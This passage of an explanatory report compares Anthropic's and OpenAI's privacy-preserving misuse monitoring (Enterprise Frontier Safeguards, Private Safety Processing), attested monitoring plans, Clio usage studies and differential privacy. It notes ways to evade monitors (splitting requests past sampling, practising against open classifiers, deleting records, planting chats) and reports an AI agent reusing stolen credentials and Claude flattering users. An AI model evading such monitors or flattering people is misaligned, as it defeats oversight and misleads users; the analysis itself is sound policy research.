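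Anthropic justified the change by saying it expected jailbreaks that try hundreds of variations of a prompt, as well as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which its classifiers might recognise only by looking across many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real attack of this kind on roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated parts of the work to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

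By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. Approved reviewers can open it only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and get logs of who viewed their data. Software deletes the text after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. The *Covered Models* page gives the period as "at least 30 days", so deletion may come later.

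The policy affected only organisations that had ZDR, since Anthropic already kept the conversations of consumers and most other customers. ZDR is not available in any workspace that can use a covered model, so a bank that wanted Fable 5 for its programmers had to give up ZDR for everything in that workspace or set up a separate workspace. On Microsoft's cloud, it needed a separate subscription.

### The customers object

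Anthropic says the businesses it consulted generally understood why it wanted the data, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR.

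That probably overstates the legal problem. The GDPR allows a supplier to hold data for 30 days if there is a legal basis and a suitable contract. US health law allows it too. OpenAI lets customers who have signed its healthcare addendum send patient information to certain services even when it retains the data.

The contracts seem to have been the harder part. Anthropic says that when a company adds a supplier that stores sensitive data, it must notify all its own customers and update its agreements with them. It also has internal rules on storing and auditing the data. A bank could do all this, but it would take a lot of work, and one reluctant client might delay it.

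### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI said, without naming Anthropic, that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had forced customers to accept data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) named the company.

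OpenAI promised to start the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. Convective reports that a phased rollout to API customers began on 22 September. The white paper exists, since OpenAI's developer documentation refers customers to one of its appendices.

The preview, and Convective's account of OpenAI's implementation guide, describe roughly these steps for a ZDR customer:

1. A request arrives, and the usual safety classifiers check it individually.
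2. If a classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling policy selects it, software encrypts the prompt and the response.
3. The software writes the encrypted record to the customer's own storage, at Amazon or Microsoft, with an expiry date 30 days later. The customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry saying where the record is, but no copy.
4. Automated systems examine related records together. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt them.
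5. When the systems find a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity, and uses them to decide whether to act against the account.
6. The customer investigates in its own records and can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text.

"Zero retention" here means OpenAI retains nothing. The customer may now hold up to 30 days of conversations that it previously didn't have to store, and its security and deletion policies have to cover them. A court that couldn't get the text from OpenAI could presumably order the customer to produce it.

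The second step may be a weakness. OpenAI built the system to catch misuse in which each request looks ordinary, but a classifier that checks single requests won't refer ordinary-looking ones, so they are stored only if the sampling policy happens to select them. Suppose an attacker splits a job into five harmless-looking requests, and the policy picks one request in ten at random. Software would need at least two of the five to compare, and the chance of storing that many is about 8%. A jailbreak with hundreds of attempts would be much easier to catch. OpenAI could improve the odds by sampling whole sessions, or by sampling some accounts more heavily.

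OpenAI reserves the right to move customers who already have ZDR to either of two alternatives. Under Private Retention, it can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer and keep the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. No person may review the text unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can also keep flagged text and have people read it, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in writing before using either alternative. These terms allow OpenAI to withdraw ZDR for individual customers and models, even though it presented Private Safety Processing as a way to continue offering ZDR.

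### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. It says it designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Anthropic had good commercial reasons to listen to them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the company makes most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

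EFS has three optional parts: storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption keys that the customer manages, and fully automated review. A customer can choose some of them without the others. With all three, the system works like this:

1. The customer's prompts and the model's outputs go into the customer's own cloud storage. Once they are there, neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy.
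2. The customer sets the access rules, holds the keys and logs every access.
3. Monitoring software reads a rolling window of this traffic. It looks for patterns such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.
4. When it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses.
5. The customer's security team collects the case from its storage or through the API, looks up the conversations behind it and decides what to do.

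Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data. The larger cost is probably staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to staff the queue of alerts itself.

EFS seems to store all of a customer's traffic for the window, while OpenAI's system stores a selection. Storing everything gives the software a better chance of connecting harmless-looking requests, but it also creates a fuller record that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

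The system entered public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). Pogorelec lists it as available on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft to follow. When customers use Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards, and the data never leave its environment. Anthropic had also promised EFS for Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, which Pogorelec does not list.

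Since September, eligible customers have been able to use the covered models with ordinary ZDR while they wait for EFS. Anthropic limits this mainly to customers' own internal applications, still checks each request as it arrives, and can withdraw the arrangement if it sees misuse. The exemption is nevertheless in tension with Anthropic's argument in June that detection requires stored data. The exempted customers are well-known firms that are unlikely to attack anyone, but their accounts would be attractive to credential thieves. Anthropic apparently decided to accept that risk for a few months.

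| Arrangement | Where the text sits | Who controls the keys | Who may read it | What the provider's staff learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ZDR | Nowhere, once the provider has processed the request | Nobody needs any | Software, while the request is open | Classifier results |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google on their own services | The provider, though eligible customers can add theirs | Software; approved reviewers after a flag | The flagged text |
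| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage, for selected exchanges | The customer | Software; the customer's staff | Category and severity |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI's storage | The customer, in the August preview | Software; people only if the law requires it | Category and severity |
| EFS with all three options | The customer's storage | The customer | Software; the customer's staff | No conversation text |

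Before EFS appeared, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that the companies differed over evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, he said, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has moved most of the way to OpenAI's position, at least for large customers. Gogia also said that a system must keep some memory to detect behaviour over time. Both designs still keep one, but in someone else's storage.

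Customer-held keys prevent a curious employee, or a hacker who copies the storage, from reading stored conversations, but they don't limit what the provider's software looks for while it has permission to read them. The model needs the prompt in plain text to answer it, and the monitoring software has to decrypt the stored records to compare them.

### When the customer is the misuser

Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank, for example, wants to know if someone has stolen its credentials or an agent has broken into a database, and it can fix either problem faster than Anthropic could. This approach also works acceptably when one employee misbehaves and the security team is honest.

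It doesn't work if the organisation itself is the attacker. The studio behind the 20 dating apps would have received a Safety Case about its own fraud and could have ignored it. Both companies reduce this risk by choosing who is eligible. A fraudulent startup would struggle to pass as a bank, though a front company with patience and money might manage it.

OpenAI's design deals with this better because the company also gets a signal. It can suspend a customer based on a category and a severity, although that is very little evidence. If it wants to see the text, it can move the customer to Safety Retention, but the required notice would warn a guilty customer to stop or go elsewhere. Anthropic's announcement of EFS says that flags go to the customer and doesn't mention a parallel signal to Anthropic. The company still checks individual requests and enforces its usage policy, but it seems to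 have less information about the patterns that EFS was built to find.

A dishonest customer could also delete the records. OpenAI requires customers to keep them for 30 days, and its index should show when one is missing. OpenAI can't recover a deleted record, but it could treat the deletion itself as a violation, much as a drug regulator can withdraw approval from a manufacturer that fails to keep records.

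Many customers also build products for their own users. If a law-software company builds its product on Claude, its clients' lawyers write the prompts, and the software company may have promised not to read them. If so, it can't look at the evidence behind a flag it receives either. An attacker who uses five such products also leaves some of the evidence in each company's storage. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the threats it wants to detect, but its preview doesn't explain how software would compare records that belong to different customers.

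### Appealing a false flag

Cybersecurity firms, vaccine laboratories and crime novelists will trigger false alarms. Under Anthropic's 30-day policy, an approved reviewer could open the conversation, see that the "attack" was a penetration test the client had paid for, and close the case. Under the newer designs, the customer's own staff do this review.

This is enough if the flag has no consequences outside the customer's organisation. But OpenAI can restrict an account because of the alert, and then the customer has to persuade a company that hasn't seen the conversation. OpenAI lets customers send it the relevant text or explain what they were doing. A software firm may be happy to do so, but a law firm may not be allowed to disclose a client's privileged papers, so the customers with the best reason to want ZDR may find it hardest to prove their innocence. An independent reviewer with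 the right clearance could help, much as a Sentinel contractor redacts medical charts before anyone judges them, but neither company's announcement mentions one.

Providers also lose a way to measure their classifiers' accuracy. When a reviewer closes a false alarm, the result helps estimate the system's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct. With EFS, those results stay with each customer's security team, and Anthropic has agreed not to train its classifiers on the data. Customers could report the verdict without the text ("false alarm, authorised test"), which would reveal little and would let the provider count its false alarms. Drug regulators have the same difficulty checking the accuracy of insurance codes, but they can ask to see some of the patients' charts.

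The person who typed the prompt has less protection than the customer. An employee whose requests appear in a Safety Case depends on the employer's disciplinary process, and the employer may not know how often such cases are wrong.

### Checking what the software looks for

Customers of either system have to trust that the monitoring software searches only for what the provider has described. Access logs can show when the software opened a record, but not what it searched for. A small change could make a classifier built to find malware look for merger plans or employees talking to journalists. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that, before the white paper, customers also had no technical description they could use to check OpenAI's claim that no person reads the content. Gogia expected verification to be harder than working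 with derived signals, which the security industry has done for a generation.

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a technical solution. It relies on a trusted execution environment, protected hardware that runs a program on data its operator can't read. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program it ran. The protocol has four main steps:

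1. The AI company and its customer write a "Plan" that states what the monitor may look for, and both sign it.
2. An open-source language model, acting as the classifier, carries out the Plan inside the protected hardware.
3. The customer checks the attestation to confirm that the agreed program is running. The system never evaluates a query outside the Plan.
4. The AI company receives the results. If it wants to look for something new, both sides have to sign again.

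Suppose the Plan covers cyberattacks and biological weapons. If an employee of the AI company, or a government, tried to search the same conversations for union organisers, the system would block the query, and the company couldn't secretly change the Plan to allow it. A contract could also forbid the search, but the customer would have trouble discovering a breach.

The proof verifies the scope of the search but not its quality. The agreed classifier might miss most attacks or wrongly flag legitimate users, such as chemistry teachers, and the attestation would still be valid. Attackers can also download an open-source classifier and practise until their prompts get through. The AI company could keep using other, secret classifiers to check live requests, but the customer couldn't verify those.

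Requiring two signatures is awkward in an emergency. If a new kind of attack appears, the company cannot search for it until thousands of customers sign a new Plan, and a customer behind the attack will refuse. A standing clause could allow urgent additions that expire after a few days unless the customer approves them. That would weaken the guarantee a little, though customers could still see each addition.

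This approach also requires trust in the hardware. Researchers have broken several generations of such chips, often by getting physical access to the machine, which a cloud operator has. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the abstract of a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's team for privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are a problem because every new version of the program produces a different attestation, so somebody has to inspect the program again.

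Even a perfect version would let only the customer verify the monitoring. Researchers, regulators and the customer's own users would still have to trust the two signatories, who could agree on a very broad Plan. OpenSAFELY goes further by publishing a log of every program that runs on patients' records. An AI company could similarly publish the Plans and the number of flags under each heading. This would reveal something to attackers, but they would learn nothing new from a heading such as "stolen credentials".

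### Why consumers don't get the same protection

Private Safety Processing is for eligible business and API customers. ZDR has never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and their data settings are unchanged. EFS also excludes consumers, and PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's June policy still applies to subscribers outside the enterprise programme. Consumers therefore have weaker protection than eligible businesses, even when they tell a chatbot about a miscarriage or an affair.

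Companies have practical reasons for keeping consumers' conversations themselves. Most people don't have a cloud storage account with their own encryption keys, and they want their old conversations to be there when they open the app. They also don't have a security team to receive flags. If a flag about a plan to poison a relative went only to the account holder, it would go to the person planning it. Companies can't screen hundreds of millions of users the way they screen a few thousand businesses, and anyone who loses an account can open a new one.

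It is less obvious who should receive a flag when the harm is to the user. Sending a Safety Case to a man whose delusions have been growing for months won't help him, and he may not want his employer or his family to get it. The model can respond more carefully without any person reading his chats, which is the purpose of OpenAI's safety summaries. Someone at the company would have to read the chats only if the company wanted to contact him or the emergency services.

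None of this is a reason why consumers should have to accept the same staff access as before. OpenAI plans to store some business customers' text on its own servers under keys that the customers control, and consumers could in principle have a similar arrangement, with the keys kept on their phones. A trusted execution environment doesn't require users to own any storage. With either approach, software could check for patterns and release the text to a reviewer only after flagging something serious. The company would lose some convenience, and people who lost their phones might lose their conversation history.

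Bargaining power probably explains as much as the engineering does. Anthropic revised a safety policy within three months because banks and law firms wouldn't buy the product otherwise. Consumers had no comparable way to negotiate. A patient in England can at least opt out of most research uses of health records, and a public body has to approve the exceptions. Someone on an ordinary chatbot plan can delete a conversation or switch products.

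## Studying conversations in aggregate and letting outsiders ask questions

Many questions about consumers' conversations can be answered with just a count. For example, a model can read the conversations and count how often a chatbot flatters people who ask about their relationships, without anyone needing to know who those people are. Anthropic has studied conversations this way since 2024 with a tool it first called Clio and now calls Anthropic Insights. In 2026 it used the tool to study questions from three outside teams.

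### From a conversation to a count

Suppose Marta, who runs the only bakery in a village of 100 people, tells Claude that she stopped taking her antidepressant last week because she felt fine. Now she gets dizzy when she bends down to the oven, and she wants to know whether it will pass. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps her chat would go through if it landed in a sample:

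1. A model reads the chat and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user wants. Its instructions are to leave out private details, so the answer might be "get advice on dizziness after stopping an antidepressant". Each attribute extracted like this is a "facet". A chat can have many, and ordinary software computes the simple ones, such as the number of messages.
2. Software turns the answer into a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, then sorts the answers into groups. Marta's lands among other questions about stopping or switching psychiatric drugs.
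3. The software drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which describes an attack on the system, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too few.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again under instructions to leave out anything private. Marta's group might become "Advise on the effects of changing psychiatric medication".
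5. A model checks every description for personal details and removes the groups that fail. A description that mentioned a village bakery should fail, because Anthropic counts a 100-person village as identifying.

The software then arranges the groups under broader headings. An analyst sees each group's title, the number of conversations in it and how it breaks down by other facets, such as language, but nothing that leads back to Marta.

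Tamkin's team measured how much private information remained at each stage. About 10% of 5,000 raw conversations contained some, as did 1.5% of the one-sentence answers and none of the final group descriptions. A model did this scoring too, though it had been right on 98% of a difficult test set. The system offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because methods such as differential privacy are hard to apply to free-text descriptions.

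To test accuracy, the team invented almost 20,000 conversations on known topics, and Clio put 94% of them under the right heading. For a second set, on topics a safety researcher cares about, such as drug manufacturing and dangerous home surgery, the figure was 84%. The team thinks some of this drop came from the test itself, because Claude was evasive when writing the conversations.

### What the counts can answer

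The method works well for common behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear, in 9% of chats where they sought guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. The company wrote artificial training conversations based on the situations in which this happened. Claude Opus 4.7 was then sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. As far as outsiders can tell, the company found and reduced this harm without anyone reading users' messages.

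A minimum group size of 50 can hide rare harms. If something goes wrong in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 250,000 contains only about 25 cases. Anthropic could take a bigger sample cheaply, since Tamkin's team put the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at $48.81. But a single case of extreme misuse will never form a group, and the team says Clio isn't useful for finding one.

Clio also can't follow a person over time. Each study draws a new random sample of conversations, so if Marta came back a week later in a worse state, that chat would probably not be in the sample, and if it were, nothing would connect it to the earlier one. The delusional spirals that Moore's team studied ran through hundreds of conversations per person. In a Clio sample they would appear as a few scattered chats about physics or destiny. Like any tool that sees only the text, Clio can't show whether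 Marta started taking her tablets again.

Anthropic removes most of these limits for its own enforcement. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the company uses a different version for safety work, which lets a small number of authorised staff link results back to individual accounts. This version skips the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. The company used it to find a network of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, and staff had to open the accounts to confirm that they were working together. The privacy-preserving version might have shown the cluster, but it would not have shown which accounts to ban.

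### How three outside teams got their questions in

In August 2026 Anthropic announced the results of a pilot in which outsiders designed their own studies. The company believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. The partners were a Stanford lab that studies language technology, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

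Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the company chose the outside teams because they had expertise it lacked and because it already knew and trusted them. Work began in February. Each team submitted a proposal with the exact questions it wanted a model to answer about every conversation. Anthropic's staff helped rephrase the questions so that the tool could handle them, then ran them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so that the teams could see real output before Anthropic used any Claude user's data. The teams could then revise their questions one last time. Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the final version, Anthropic ran it, and its staff read every group description before handing over the results. The teams then had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first write-up.

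The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, including the banks and law firms that had fought over data retention. Stanford and Oxford received results from Claude.ai chats on the Free, Pro and Max plans. METR's results came from Claude Code, and only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such condition for the chats. It relies on its privacy policy, which allows it to analyse aggregated and anonymised use.

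Under the contracts, Anthropic could object on four grounds: users' privacy, information that would help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. It had no say over the conclusions, and the teams were free to publish results that embarrassed the company. Anthropic removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended groups in each study, covering 3% to 4.3% of the conversations, and gave a short reason each time. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions. That may well be right, but nobody outside the company can check. Accuracy is also the only one of the four grounds that could be used to object to almost any unwelcome result.

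Accounts of what is missing also differ. Anthropic says it shared most of the groups that described misuse and cut only those that showed how users had got around its safeguards. The Stanford paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), says the company removed fewer than 5% of conversations "that did not comply with their usage policies". Someone using the data to count misuse would conclude from that description that Anthropic had taken the misuse out.

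### What the teams found

None of the three studies measures how often Claude harms anyone. Stanford's comes closest to addressing safety, because it measures how much is at stake in the work people give Claude. Of the conversations that involved a task, 56% were at least "consequential", meaning the work affected other people, was hard to undo or could have serious consequences if it went wrong. Anthropic summarized this as "over half of Claude conversations", but 34% of conversations involved no task, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. Legal and financial guidance had the highest stakes.

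In 72% of conversations the user led and Claude assisted, and in personal medical guidance Claude worked largely on its own in only 4.9%. Users copied answers unchanged less often as the stakes rose. On high-stakes tasks, the top category, people reworked Claude's answer in 52% of conversations, down from 60% on consequential tasks, and mainly asked for explanations in 21%, up from 11%. Shao's team first describes this shift as users scrutinising the answer most closely where it matters most, but later warns that it might mean weaker human oversight. The team couldn't read any of the chats, though reading twenty would probably help to decide between the two interpretations.

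About half of the conversations contained some "friction", such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. Hallucination, where the model makes something up, was the source in 8.3% of those, or roughly 4% of all conversations. The true figure is presumably higher, since a hallucination that neither the user nor the labelling model detects isn't counted as friction. Some users tried to get past a refusal with urgency, emotional appeals or claims of authority. The researchers correctly coded this as an active way of recovering from friction, but a safety team would also want to know what Claude had refused to do.

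Oxford's study is the one about wellbeing, and only early results are out. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, to push back when it refused or disagreed, and to become more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. Their mix of absorption, frustration and enjoyment looked much like that of people browsing the web. These are correlations, so Claude's warmth may improve users' moods or result from them. Claude also judged both sides of each conversation, and if it took a friendly tone as a sign of happiness, that alone would produce the link between warmth and positivity.

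METR studied how much time coding agents save by comparing users' actual time to Claude's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. These estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR's interest in safety is less direct here, as it wants to know how fast AI is speeding up research, including research on AI.

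Anthropic has published the outputs the three teams received, so anyone can reanalyse the counts. Stanford's paper appeared in November, but Anthropic's announcement still lists the Oxford and METR papers as unfinished.

### Answers that nobody could check

Shao and colleagues' main complaint is that they couldn't compare the model's labels with the conversations behind them. Beforehand, they had labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each question and compared their labels with the model's. These agreed 56% of the time at first, so the team rewrote the instructions until the two sets of labels matched on all ten.

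This is a weak test. A model that is right three times out of four would get all ten of a fresh set of conversations right about once in 18 attempts, and the team had already adjusted the instructions to fit these ten. The conversations also came from WildChat, which Anthropic reports people use more casually and creatively than Claude, so some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's own researchers avoid this by revising their questions over several weeks, but outsiders couldn't because each new dataset would have needed another privacy review.

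METR had an easier time studying its own staff. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff. To check whether software-generated messages had been mixed in with those that people typed, the researcher could simply read 100 of them, and found no obvious errors.

Anthropic warns anyone using the data that a model required to answer a question about every conversation will give an answer even when the conversation doesn't contain one. Asked about a user's attitude to running, it might report that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes exercise. If asked about problems, it will find some. The instructions for describing groups also slightly favour titles that clearly name harmful behaviour, so a correct answer given without hedging may end up under "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore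 advises against using these descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. A researcher who wants a rate should give the model fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable".

Even then, the accuracy of the rate depends on the model's judgement. The published accuracy figures are for topics, and Anthropic says that nobody validated questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions for the original paper. Drug researchers have the same problem with billing codes, and they address it by checking some of the patients' charts.

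Anthropic's own economists have meanwhile gone beyond what the partners were given. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the company now samples some conversations every day and has linked people's survey answers to their use of Claude while keeping the privacy protections. That survey was about work, but researchers could use a similar one to ask people how they have been sleeping or whether they see friends less than they did, and compare the answers with their use of the chatbot. This would supply some of the information about users' lives that conversations lack.

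OpenAI also has a research data programme, the Economic Research Exchange. It appears from its name to focus on jobs and productivity, so it seems an unlikely route for studying delusions or self-harm.

### Conversations that anyone can read

Researchers who want to read the text can use public collections. WildChat holds about a million conversations, collected by offering people free use of two OpenAI models on a public website. LMSYS-Chat-1M is about the same size and came from a site where visitors compare models. Researchers can study either collection without a company's approval, and a second team can check the first team's labels line by line.

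WildChat and LMSYS attract an unusual mix of users. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both datasets, a large share of WildChat consisted of requests for prompts to feed into an image generator. LMSYS contained many attempts to test the models' limits, including a large group of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. LMSYS would therefore greatly overstate how common harmful requests are on an ordinary chatbot. Both datasets would probably understate how often people confide in a chatbot late at night, because few would choose a public research site for that.

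The AI Observatory tries to do better by combining 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, all collected with users' consent, Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and come from 5,000 users and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Anka Reuel, who leads the project with Shayne Longpre, says of the companies' own reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." The Observatory can at least show whether a company's description of its users seems out of line with data collected by others.

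The collection is less useful for studying harms that develop slowly. Its conversations average about seven messages, counting both sides, while those of the 19 users in Moore's study averaged 82. It is also spread over 52 models, which leaves fewer than 500 conversations per model, and many of those models are no longer in use.

Moore's logs came from people who donated them. Donation is the only source of chats that lets researchers ask the user what happened next. Nicholas's proposed legal safe harbor would make donating easier, though the sample would still be skewed. Donated chats also describe husbands, colleagues and children who never agreed to the donation.

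### Asking people to report

All these methods search conversations for harm, but Dai and colleagues propose starting with people who think they have been harmed. In "aggregated individual reporting", anyone affected by an AI system can report a specific experience. An administrator decides in advance what pattern would lead to action, and combines the reports over time. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outsider such as a regulator or a charity.

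One of their cases is a hospital whose doctors use an AI tool to write up appointments. A doctor who spots an error sends in a note, the tool's text and the corrections. A single wrong dose might be a fluke, but if the reports show that the tool tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff and tell the manufacturer. For ChatGPT, they imagine users submitting transcripts, and OpenAI withdrawing a model version if enough transcripts show the same dangerous behaviour.

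Bug bounties also invite reports, but companies mostly use them to fix faults one at a time. Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about any AI system, which reveal little about how one model behaves. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system of the kind they propose in mainstream use for AI. Social media is a poor substitute because a complaint has to be funny or shocking to spread, but it does contain information. In a separate analysis of the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, Dai's team found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and that someone watching the forum could have noticed the increase almost as it happened.

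Privacy is much less of a problem here, since people choose what to send. But as with spontaneous reports to drug regulators, nobody can use these reports to calculate how often a problem occurs. A man who believes a chatbot has revealed his destiny won't report it, but his sister might, and the proposal includes users' loved ones among the people who could.

Reports and aggregate counts would work better together. If forty families described the same kind of spiral, a researcher would know what to look for and could use a tool like Clio to estimate how common the warning signs are among other users. Drug regulators use reports and insurance records in much the same way.

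### Beside the medical systems

| Source | Who approves a study | Can an outsider repeat it? | Can anyone check a single case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Anthropic | No, but anyone can reanalyse the published counts | Not in research runs |
| Public chat collections | Nobody | Yes | The text, but not what happened to the person |
| Donated logs | The donors, and usually an ethics board | Only if the donors allow it | Yes, by asking the donor |
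| Aggregated individual reports | Whoever runs the collection | Depends on what the administrator shares | Often, by asking the person who reported |
| OpenSAFELY | NHS England | Yes, with approval, once the program is public | Not by the researcher |
| Sentinel | The FDA | Outsiders can try the program on other data | Yes, through the insurer or hospital |

As with OpenSAFELY, researchers in the pilot send in questions and get back checked results without seeing a record. But NHS England, which approves OpenSAFELY studies, doesn't make the drugs being studied, whereas Anthropic makes the model and also chose the researchers, ran their questions, reviewed the output and paid for the computing. There is no sign that Anthropic abused this position, and its contracts were better than they had to be. Still, a team that wanted to count how often Claude encourages people to stop taking their medication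 would first need Anthropic's approval.

Repeating a study is hard even for Anthropic, because the model words its answers slightly differently each time, so two runs on the same conversations produce different groups. Stanford published the full text of its questions, so another team could try them on WildChat, but only Anthropic can run them again on Claude users' conversations.

The missing chart review would be the easiest thing to add. Tamkin's team had people read 200 conversations to check the model's summaries, and a few authorised employees can already open the records behind a group. An outside reviewer, working on Anthropic's premises under the same rules, could read a couple of hundred chats for each study and report only how often the label was right. A few hundred users would lose some privacy to a stranger, but the study's numbers would be more believable. Anthropic hasn't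 proposed this. After an outside privacy audit of the pilot, it plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which protects people better but hides more of the rare harms.

Anthropic has no obligation to run a second round. It says the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, and that it is still working out whether it can expand the programme. It could also loosen the protections. In 2024 Tamkin and colleagues listed the lack of analysis by geography as one of Clio's safeguards, but Stanford's data now divide conversations among 153 countries. Countries are such broad categories that this probably endangers nobody, but the company made the rule and could drop it without asking anyone. Researchers have a legal claim to data only where a law such as the EU's Article 40 applies. Anyone can download the counts from the pilot, so they will stay available whatever Anthropic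 decides, but they describe a few weeks in the spring of 2026 and models that the company has since replaced.

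## What mathematics says about privacy and rare harms

Anthropic protects users in its aggregate studies by dropping small groups, and it plans to raise the minimum group size. Arithmetic shows how rare a harm can be before such a rule hides it. Google has built a stronger guarantee, differential privacy, into its systems for studying chatbot use, which limits the study of rare harms in a different way. A company can't use either method to identify which account to act on.

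### Two definitions of privacy

K-anonymity, which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney described in 2002, requires each person in a dataset to match at least k − 1 others on the details that could identify them. If k is 50 and a table lists age band, sex and district, every combination in the table must fit at least 50 people. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for published totals, in which a system releases a figure only if at least k devices contributed to it. Clio's minimum group size is a rule of this kind.

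Putting people in a large group does little to protect their privacy if they all have the same secret. If 50 men in one district all asked about HIV treatment, anyone who knows that a neighbour is in the group also knows what he asked. An attacker can also fill the group with fake chats, for example by planting 49 that resemble the target's. *CLIOPATRA* describes such an attack.

Differential privacy puts the condition on the procedure that produces a result. Let M be the procedure, x a dataset, and x′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition: M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

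Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

In other words, whatever the company publishes, it would have been almost as likely to publish the same thing without the conversation in which Marta, the village baker, asked about her antidepressant. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 1 they can differ by a factor of 2.7, so someone who was 50% sure that Marta's chat was in the data could end up at most 73% sure. At ε = 0.04 the limit is 51%. According to *Formally Private Case Studies*, the US Census Bureau used ε = 17.14 for its 2020 file on persons, which allows a factor of about 28 million. The real leakage may be far smaller than this worst case, but the formula alone guarantees very little at that level.

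The δ (delta) allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails. This matters when a category's name can reveal something, since publishing the category "asked about ultramarine" shows that somebody asked about it. Damien Desfontaines, on his blog Ted is writing things, works through a rule that publishes a category only if its count, after random noise is added, reaches 5. A category with one person in it is still published 0.6% of the time.

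*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) treats ε as a budget for privacy loss. Anyone can analyse a private result further without adding to that loss, but each new analysis of the original data increases the total. Twelve monthly counts at ε = 1 each, all drawn from the same people's records, can bring the total to as much as 12. Post-deployment monitoring has no natural end, so a company either lets the total keep rising or promises each user protection for only one month's data at a time.

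### How many conversations it takes

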